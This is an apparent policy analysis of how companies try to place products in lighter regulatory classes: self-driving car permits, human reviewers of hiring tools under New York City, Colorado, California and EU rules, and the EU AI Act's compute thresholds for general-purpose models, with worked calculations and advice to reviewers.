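Uber's comparison had some basis. Its cars and some cars on sale both steered themselves under supervision, and the definition did not make clear whether "capability" meant what a car could do at the time or what its developer was trying to achieve. But Uber was developing cars that would eventually need no driver, and it announced the service as "self-driving". A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, then obtained a California permit in March 2017.

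The permit application cost only $150, so the fee cannot be why Uber refused. Permit holders also had to report crashes and publish how often a human took over from the software. A reviewer who wants to know why a company is resisting a class should look at all the duties that come with it, including any that would reveal how well the product works.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla sold its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In late 2020, it told the California DMV that neither was an autonomous system. That placed them at Level 2, so Tesla did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit for its customers' cars or have to report how often they took over the driving.

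In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers. It cited the product names and a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to stay attentive, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. An administrative law judge found against Tesla. The DMV adopted the decision in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to comply before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding.

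The ruling concerned advertising and did not change the system's automation level. The DMV treated Tesla's description to regulators as accurate and its description to buyers as misleading. This was probably correct for a system that needed constant supervision, but if a system drives well enough for hours at a time, some people will stop watching the road whatever the manufacturer calls it.

### What regulators and buyers hear

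WHOOP, Uber and Tesla each gave the regulator a more modest account of a product than the public received:

| Company | Account to the regulator | Account to the public |
|---|---|---|
| WHOOP | Blood Pressure Insights is a wellness feature | The band that provides it is "medical-grade" |
| Uber | The cars need a human monitor and are not autonomous | "Self-driving" Ubers have arrived |
| Tesla | The features do not make the car autonomous | The car has "Full Self-Driving Capability" |

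Ford did much the same when it declared its vans as passenger vehicles but advertised their cargo space. This gap between classification and marketing arises because a lighter class usually depends on a product doing less than what customers pay for. A reviewer can find the gap with little effort by comparing the classification file with what the company tells customers and investors.

A gap between a company's accounts of its product is not enough to show which account is true. The FDA concluded that WHOOP's product belonged in the stricter class, and the DMV concluded the same about Uber's, but in Tesla's case the DMV objected to the advertising and did not change the product's class. Companies can also close a gap by editing their advertisements, and a company that understates its product to everybody will have no gap. The reviewer still has to test what the product does, for example by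 checking whether a "wellness" band tells a user with a high reading to see a doctor.

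## Human involvement as a dividing line

Uber argued that its test cars were not autonomous because an employee monitored each one. Employers can make a similar argument about hiring software, because several laws apply only when a tool replaces a human decision or strongly shapes it. An employer can move its tool out of the regulated class by adding a person to the process, or by describing someone already involved as the real decision-maker.

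Legislators have a good reason to make a tool's class depend on human involvement. A score that nobody acts on can't keep an applicant from getting a job, and a recruiter who reads every CV may catch the tool's mistakes. But an employer can also get its tool into the lighter class by appointing a reviewer who approves the output without examining it.

### What a nominal reviewer changes

Yew and colleagues call such reviewers "human veneers". They cite research showing that people tend to over-rely on AI advice and often pass on its inaccuracies and biases. On that evidence, adding a reviewer does not by itself make a tool safer.

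Suppose a tool rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who reinstates 18 of the 900 roughly at random will catch about one of the 50 errors. To do better, the reviewer has to disagree with the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which requires time, information other than the score, and the authority to overrule it.

An employer has little financial reason to pay for slow human review if a quick one earns the same exemption. In comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 30,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 full-time employees. Clicking "approve" after ten seconds on each would take one employee about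 half a year.

Exempting tools because a human reviews them can remove the duties that would make the review useful. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including measures against over-reliance. Yew and colleagues point out that nobody has to take these precautions if the Act does not cover the tool.

### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

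The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three ways of using a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking:

1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision.

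The law can still cover a tool when a person makes the final decision. In the Department's example, an employer needs an audit for a tool that screens CVs at an early stage and plays no part in the final hiring decision.

The second part is easier to exploit. If an employer gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's rating, the score does not have more weight than any other criterion, but it may still decide nearly every outcome. Suppose recruiters rate almost everyone 6, 7 or 8 out of 10 while the tool uses the whole scale from 0 to 10. The recruiter's rating can then move a candidate's average by one point, and the tool's score can move it by five. Anyone checking the weights should therefore look at how much the scores on each criterion vary, as well as the percentages in the hiring policy.

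Critics objected to the definition while the city was still drafting it. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the proposed rule defined the tools too narrowly, since the law was meant to cover all those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. This fairly summarizes the second part of the definition, but an employer also has to check the other two.

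In practice, the employer decides whether its use of a tool meets the definition. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties because they give the scores different weight in their decisions. The law places no duties on the vendor, and the city keeps no central collection of audits. A job applicant therefore cannot tell from the software's name whether the employer needs an audit.

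### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

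After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they do not establish it. The study lists seven possible reasons for missing documents. One is that an employer sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows. The other six could explain a missing audit, and they have different legal consequences:

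| Why no audit is visible | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
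| It published the audit somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

An employer with no covered tool doesn't publish an audit, and neither does one that hides a covered tool, so a missing audit isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

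Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but nobody outside those companies could check. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether. Avoiding the law by not using the tools is legal, and it removes whatever risk they posed to applicants in the city.

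The published audits are also suspiciously favourable. An audit's impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so if 40% of women and 50% of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

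Those clients may have had a rational motive. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published audit with bad ratios could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. An employer with bad results therefore has more reason than other employers to decide that its tool is not covered by the law.

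A later search had similar results. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports and located audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That figure has the same limitation, because it does not show how many of those companies used a covered tool in New York City.

### The State Comptroller's audit

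An authority that can demand internal records could find out which employers are wrong about their status. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

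The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Better call handling would help only applicants who know that a tool assessed them, and an employer that treats its tool as outside the law does not send applicants the notice that would tell them.

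The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department had chosen the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits. Both reviews could therefore find defects in the audits of employers that accepted that the law applied to them, but neither could estimate how many others had wrongly decided it did not.

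*Null Compliance* had attributed part of the problem to the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could start looking for hidden tools without new legislation.

The department has not committed to doing so. It responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to use interviews and tool demonstrations, which could reveal whether a recruiter's review is nominal. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Its confidence about compliance is hard to justify, because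 its method mostly reveals employers that have come forward.

### Colorado's "substantial factor" and what replaced it

Colorado's 2024 AI law applied to systems that made an important decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in one. Under its definition, a system's output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. An employer therefore could not avoid the law merely by showing that a recruiter made the final decision.

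That law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that repealed and reenacted the earlier provisions (Colorado Department of Law, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*). The new law applies from 1 January 2027.

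The current test is whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome. Under the old definition, it was enough that the output could change the outcome. Proving an actual effect requires showing what a recruiter, for example, would have decided without the tool's score.

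Colorado's draft rules include a rebuttable presumption that an AI system's output materially influenced a decision. The August version covered outputs relating to an individual, such as a rank or score. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the presumption applied if the outcome was consistent with the output and the decision-maker had either reviewed the output or used it to screen what they saw. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The rules would not cover tools used solely to organise, summarise or present information for human review.

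The August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second would make it easier for companies to argue that a tool was outside the law. The state chose the second in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, lists the evidence an employer could use, including consistently applied hard cut-offs and an independent review of substantial information.

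Crenshaw still objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is statistically sound. Suppose a recruiter and a tool each classify 90% of applicants correctly as suitable or unsuitable, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants even if the recruiter never sees the tool's output, since both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

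But the employer has the records needed to rebut the presumption. Crenshaw wants to drop the trigger and rely on factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. An investigator would then have to establish from outside how a recruiter reached a decision. The presumption seems better, provided that employers can rebut it with stronger evidence than a ticked box. For instance, a recruiter could save a rating of each CV before the software displays its score.

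Industry groups also prefer California's narrower wording. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, contrasts Colorado's threshold with California's regulations, which cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a California business's technology does not meet that description if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so a purely nominal reviewer is not enough. The weakness of this test is that a business can easily document training and authority, while the analysis happens mostly in the reviewer's head.

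### Workday's "controlling" factor

Workday, which sells recruitment software, has promoted a higher threshold. Yew and colleagues report that the company's proposed AI policies would cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. They suggest that Workday could then argue that the rules don't cover software that merely collates signals about candidates.

This differs greatly from Colorado's wording. If a score, an interview and a reference all affect who gets a job, the score can materially influence the decision without controlling it. Almost any employer that keeps a human in the process could say that the human controls the decision. Workday may sincerely believe that only tools that effectively make decisions alone should carry heavy duties, but it also sells products that would benefit from the narrower class.

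### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different way for a company to rely on a human decision-maker. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

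EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only a lender's refusal counted as a decision, having a bank employee glance at the credit score might have been enough to avoid the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

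The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's act counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender probably would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had also found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The ruling makes a nominal reviewer much less useful, because the decision can happen before the reviewer is involved. But a court still has to determine how heavily the recipient relies on the score. The case concerned credit, so applying it to a hiring tool requires an argument by analogy, which is strongest when an outside vendor scores the candidates.

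### Why a reviewer does not change the use under the AI Act

The European Commission takes another approach in paragraphs 70 and 71 of its draft guidelines. It holds that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it cannot take the system out of Annex III. For example, a tool for ranking job applicants has the same purpose even when a recruiter checks the list. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the high-risk class.

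Human involvement can affect a system's classification only within the Article 6(3) filter, where it may help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, or that the tool improves work a person has already completed. The Commission adds that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". In one of its examples, a background-checking tool labels applicants low, medium or high risk. The tool is classified as high-risk even though a person formally reviews the results, because the labels heavily influence who advances.

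The degree of influence still matters to some extent. The Commission says that a tool evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision-making process, while one that displays an unaltered employment history may be outside the listed use. A provider could therefore argue that its output is only information. But that argument would be about what the tool produces, which an inspector can see without observing recruiters at work.

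A company could also try to avoid the Act's rules by using human reviewers in another country. Yew and colleagues imagine a company that runs a model outside the EU, where its staff use the output to make decisions affecting people in the EU. The company could claim that only the human decision, not the AI's output, is used in the EU. The Act's preamble weakens this claim by extending the law to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. If staff in Toronto forward the tool's top ten names to an office in Paris unchanged, the output has plainly reached the EU. The claim is more plausible if they write their own assessments.

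### One CV-ranking tool under each test

Suppose a vendor's tool gives each of 400 applications for one job a score from 0 to 100. Under the employer's written policy, the score, the applicant's experience and the recruiter's impression count equally. In practice, the recruiter opens only the ten highest-scoring CVs and invites all ten applicants to an interview. A second employer buys the same tool, but its recruiter reads and rates every CV before seeing any scores.

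| Test | Recruiter opens only the top ten | Recruiter rates every CV first |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered, because the score alone eliminated 390 people | Probably not covered, unless the score outweighs or overrules the recruiter's ratings |
| Colorado's interim draft | Presumed covered, with little evidence to rebut it | Presumed covered if the result matches the score, but the saved ratings could rebut this |
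| California | Covered, because the recruiter did not analyse other information about the 390 | Not covered if the recruiter understands the score and has authority to decide |
| "Controlling" factor | Disputed, because the employer can say that the recruiter approved the list | Not covered |
| SCHUFA, by analogy | The score is probably a decision in itself | The score is probably not a decision |
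| AI Act, under the draft guidelines | High-risk | High-risk |

The first employer could easily make an honest mistake in New York City. Its lawyers might read the policy, see three equal weights and conclude that the law does not apply. But the policy describes how the recruiter compares the ten finalists, and the score was the only factor for everyone else.

The second employer runs a safer process, and most of the tests put its tool in a lighter class. The AI Act does not, which may seem unfair to a company that pays someone to read 400 CVs. But under the Act, the vendor does not have to predict how each customer's recruiters will behave. Under the American laws, the same tool can change class when a busier recruiter takes over from a colleague.

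An investigator can usually tell the two employers apart from the software's logs, which may record how many CVs the recruiter opened, how long the recruiter spent on them, and whether the recruiter rated applicants before or after seeing the score. A low rate of overruling the tool is weaker evidence, since a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree. A more direct test is to give recruiters some fictional applications with the scores reversed. If they invite the applicants with the highest scores, their review is nominal.

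## Applying compute and revenue thresholds to models

How a recruiter uses a hiring tool can change the tool's class, but the language model inside it may also write poems and debug software. Because a general-purpose model has no single use to classify, the AI Act sorts such models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. California and New York combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue.

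### The 2023 dispute over model rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the Parliament wanted binding duties for what it called foundation models, and by October 2023 negotiators were moving towards tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies competing with much richer American ones. The Parliament refused to leave the largest models without binding rules.

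Under the December 2023 compromise, all providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, while only providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Negotiators set the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 operations, which very few models had reached. The think tank CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that this parallel regime may lock in particular technologies and fail to capture the true level of risk.

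### 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rather than the Act. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if, in an exceptional case, it performs a wide range of tasks well.

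The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is 100 times higher. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and these capabilities put the model in the systemic-risk class.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still falls in the systemic-risk class as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But under the current rules, only two events oblige a provider to notify the Commission: exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or modifying a systemic-risk model with more than a third of its original training compute. The developer of an unusually efficient model may therefore owe the full set of duties without having to notify the Commission that the model exists.

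### The arithmetic

For most large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust its parameters.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the provider should count only those. The table uses approximate published figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, and for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse Chinese model.

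| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Presumed systemic-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

Someone who estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute using all 671 billion of its parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and unintentionally put the model in the wrong class.

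A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 chips running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second in total. They would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days and reach the total for Llama 3.1 405B after about 69. The easiest mistake is to use the wrong peak speed, because chipmakers often advertise a figure about twice as high that applies only to a special kind of calculation.

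The European Commission lets providers choose between two methods of estimating training compute and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. A provider could also run both calculations and report whichever result is below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends requiring both figures, because a large difference between them would suggest an error or deliberate misreporting.

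### What goes into the total

The formula covers only the training of the model's own parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, providers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which can be considerably more. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Tests that do not improve the model |
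| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model used for distillation |
| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
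| | Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something |

Suppose a company trains a model the size of Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which are synthetic text from a 405-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic text adds 4.1 × 10^24 operations. With training included, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the company had generated 10 trillion tokens and kept the better half, it would have to count the operations used to generate all 10 trillion, which come to 8.1 × 10^24.

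The company could then publish the 5 trillion tokens. Its reportable total would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply, although the model would be identical. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason is sound for text a developer collects from the web, but not for text it generated itself. Publication may help other researchers, but it does not reduce the model's risk. A reviewer should therefore ask who created each large public dataset and when it became public.

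Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design training that technically complies but defeats the purpose of the count.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will meet it. This can happen before training begins, because a company plans how it will use thousands of chips before reserving them for months. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know they will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts.

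The notification must include the compute figure to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring, even after release. If pre-training takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations and later training adds 5 × 10^23, the model crosses the threshold during an update its engineers may consider routine.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all existing threshold rules rely on self-reported compute. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions in the AI Office's first requests, sent in August 2026. A company that had wrongly kept its model out of that class might not have received those questions.

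### Rebutting the presumption

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption presents its arguments with the notification. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to include details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

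Each model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the most advanced in 2024, but the provider of a new model trained with the same compute in 2026 could plausibly argue that it is a generation behind.

A provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but dispute that it poses systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act's separate definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm. The Commission leaves this argument open, but does not let a provider leave the class by pointing to its safeguards, since a model that needs safeguards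 against systemic risk still poses that risk.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if the Commission accepts them. If the facts later change substantially or prove misleading, the provider must notify again.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the data, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider must wait at least six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify it, but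 then the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper's reasons are ESM3's state-of-the-art abilities in protein design and the explicit mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII.

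It is harder to tell whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but it generates proteins, so it fails the half of the Commission's indicative test that concerns output. The guidelines also exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. If the Commission decided that protein design was one narrow task, it could not designate ESM3, however dangerous the proteins might be.

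### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company has all the duties of that class and must notify the Commission. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

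A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed number instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider under the rule. But if the company used the same amount to train a new model, the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

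Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model. A company might do this with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. The one-third rule is only indicative, though, and what matters is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, which a company that checks only its compute would not expect.

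### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". This is the most obvious way to stay under the compute threshold, because the rule excludes the compute used to train parent models. Suppose the student is the size of Llama 3 70B, and a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates 1 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. The developer counts 6.3 × 10^24 operations for training the student and 8 × 10^23 for generating the text, or about 7.1 × 10^24 in total. If it also had to count the teacher's training, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25.

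The exclusion has limits. The teacher in this example could generate about 4.6 trillion private tokens before the total reached 10^25 operations. In another form of distillation, the teacher processes all the training text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Running a teacher of this size over 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission does not mention this case, but its general rule suggests that the developer should count those operations. If the developer creates the student by removing parts of the teacher and training the remaining weights further, it probably also has to count the teacher's training compute, because the Commission counts the compute behind a model's starting weights. The exclusion for parent models suggests the opposite, and the guidelines do not resolve the conflict.

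Always counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put some models in the strict class for no benefit, since a small model for phones may learn from a very large one and still be far less capable. Excluding that compute causes more trouble when a company keeps a powerful teacher for internal use and sells only a student that performs nearly as well. The Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as the same model, but the student has its own run, so this practice does not link it to the teacher.

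A reviewer should ask which models produced the training data and compare the student model's results with the teacher model's. If the student matches the teacher on dangerous tasks, the Commission has grounds to consider designation.

### Training smaller models for longer

Developers often train a small model on far more text than a larger one would need to reach the same quality, because a small model is cheaper to run. This does not in itself lower training compute, since the formula multiplies parameters by tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens.

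Longer training can put a smaller model in a stricter class than a larger one. One of the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22. Only the smaller model exceeds the lower threshold. A developer that says its model is "too small" for a class may be referring to its parameter count, which does not determine the class.

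A developer can stay under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by stopping training early. If this makes the model noticeably weaker, the lighter class may be justified. A run that ends at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP while the model is still improving steadily deserves a closer look, especially if another company soon continues the training.

### Moving computation to use time

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons at length before it answers, or makes many attempts and chooses the best. A 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write one answer of 1,000 tokens, and 1,000 times as many to write 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. None of these operations count towards the 10^25 threshold, because the Act counts only computation meant to improve the model before deployment.

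According to Ansari, the EU threshold, the revoked American reporting rule and Britain's emerging voluntary regime all leave out the compute a model uses when answering. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. This ratio is an illustration, not an experimental result.

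A company that avoids the threshold by using longer reasoning pays for the extra computation with every question. That would be expensive for a popular chatbot but cheap for someone who needs the answer to a single dangerous question. Most developers have ordinary commercial reasons for using longer reasoning, so a reviewer can infer little about their motives from it. The reviewer should therefore ask for test results at the largest use-time computation budget that customers can buy, not just at the default setting.

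The boundary between training and use is also unclear. If a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the best ones, the developer should count the computation for all 100, but attempts made for a customer do not count. A developer that saves the answers its model generates for customers and later trains a new model on them may have to count that computation too, at least on a literal reading.

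### Splitting a training run

A company can't avoid the 10^25 compute threshold by training two halves of a model separately and merging them, because the European Commission counts the compute used for both sets of weights. Splitting the training between companies is more likely to work. Suppose Company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and releases it, and Company B modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But B's addition is only 31% of the original compute, so B does not become a provider under the one-third rule, and A's own model is still below the threshold. Neither company would have to notify the Commission.

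This works only if B is independent of A. If B trains the model on A's behalf, the Commission treats the work as part of A's model and adds the two figures. A reviewer should look for shared owners, a contract that predates the release, or an arrangement that leaves A in control of the weights.

Poor records can also lead a provider to misclassify a model by accident. One team may run the pre-training, another the fine-tuning and a third the generation of synthetic data, each with its own cost code. If the provider reports only the first team's figure and the other two bring the total above the threshold, it has misclassified the model. A dishonest provider could label part of the training "exploratory research", which does not count towards the total. That label is wrong if any weights or private data from the work ended up in the final model, and the training records should show whether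 they did.

### Efficiency gains and gaming

Better data and algorithms also reduce training compute, and developers would want them even without the threshold. To separate real efficiency from gaming, a reviewer can ask whether the developer would have made the same choice without the rule. The answer is clearly yes for a method that halves the cost of training, and probably no for publishing a private dataset shortly before the notification deadline.

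A developer may stay under a compute threshold by finding a better algorithm or by underreporting the compute it used. The difference matters for judging the developer, but less for judging the model. If two such models are equally capable, the efficiently trained one is no safer. Its developer has done nothing wrong, but the model may still belong in the strict class.

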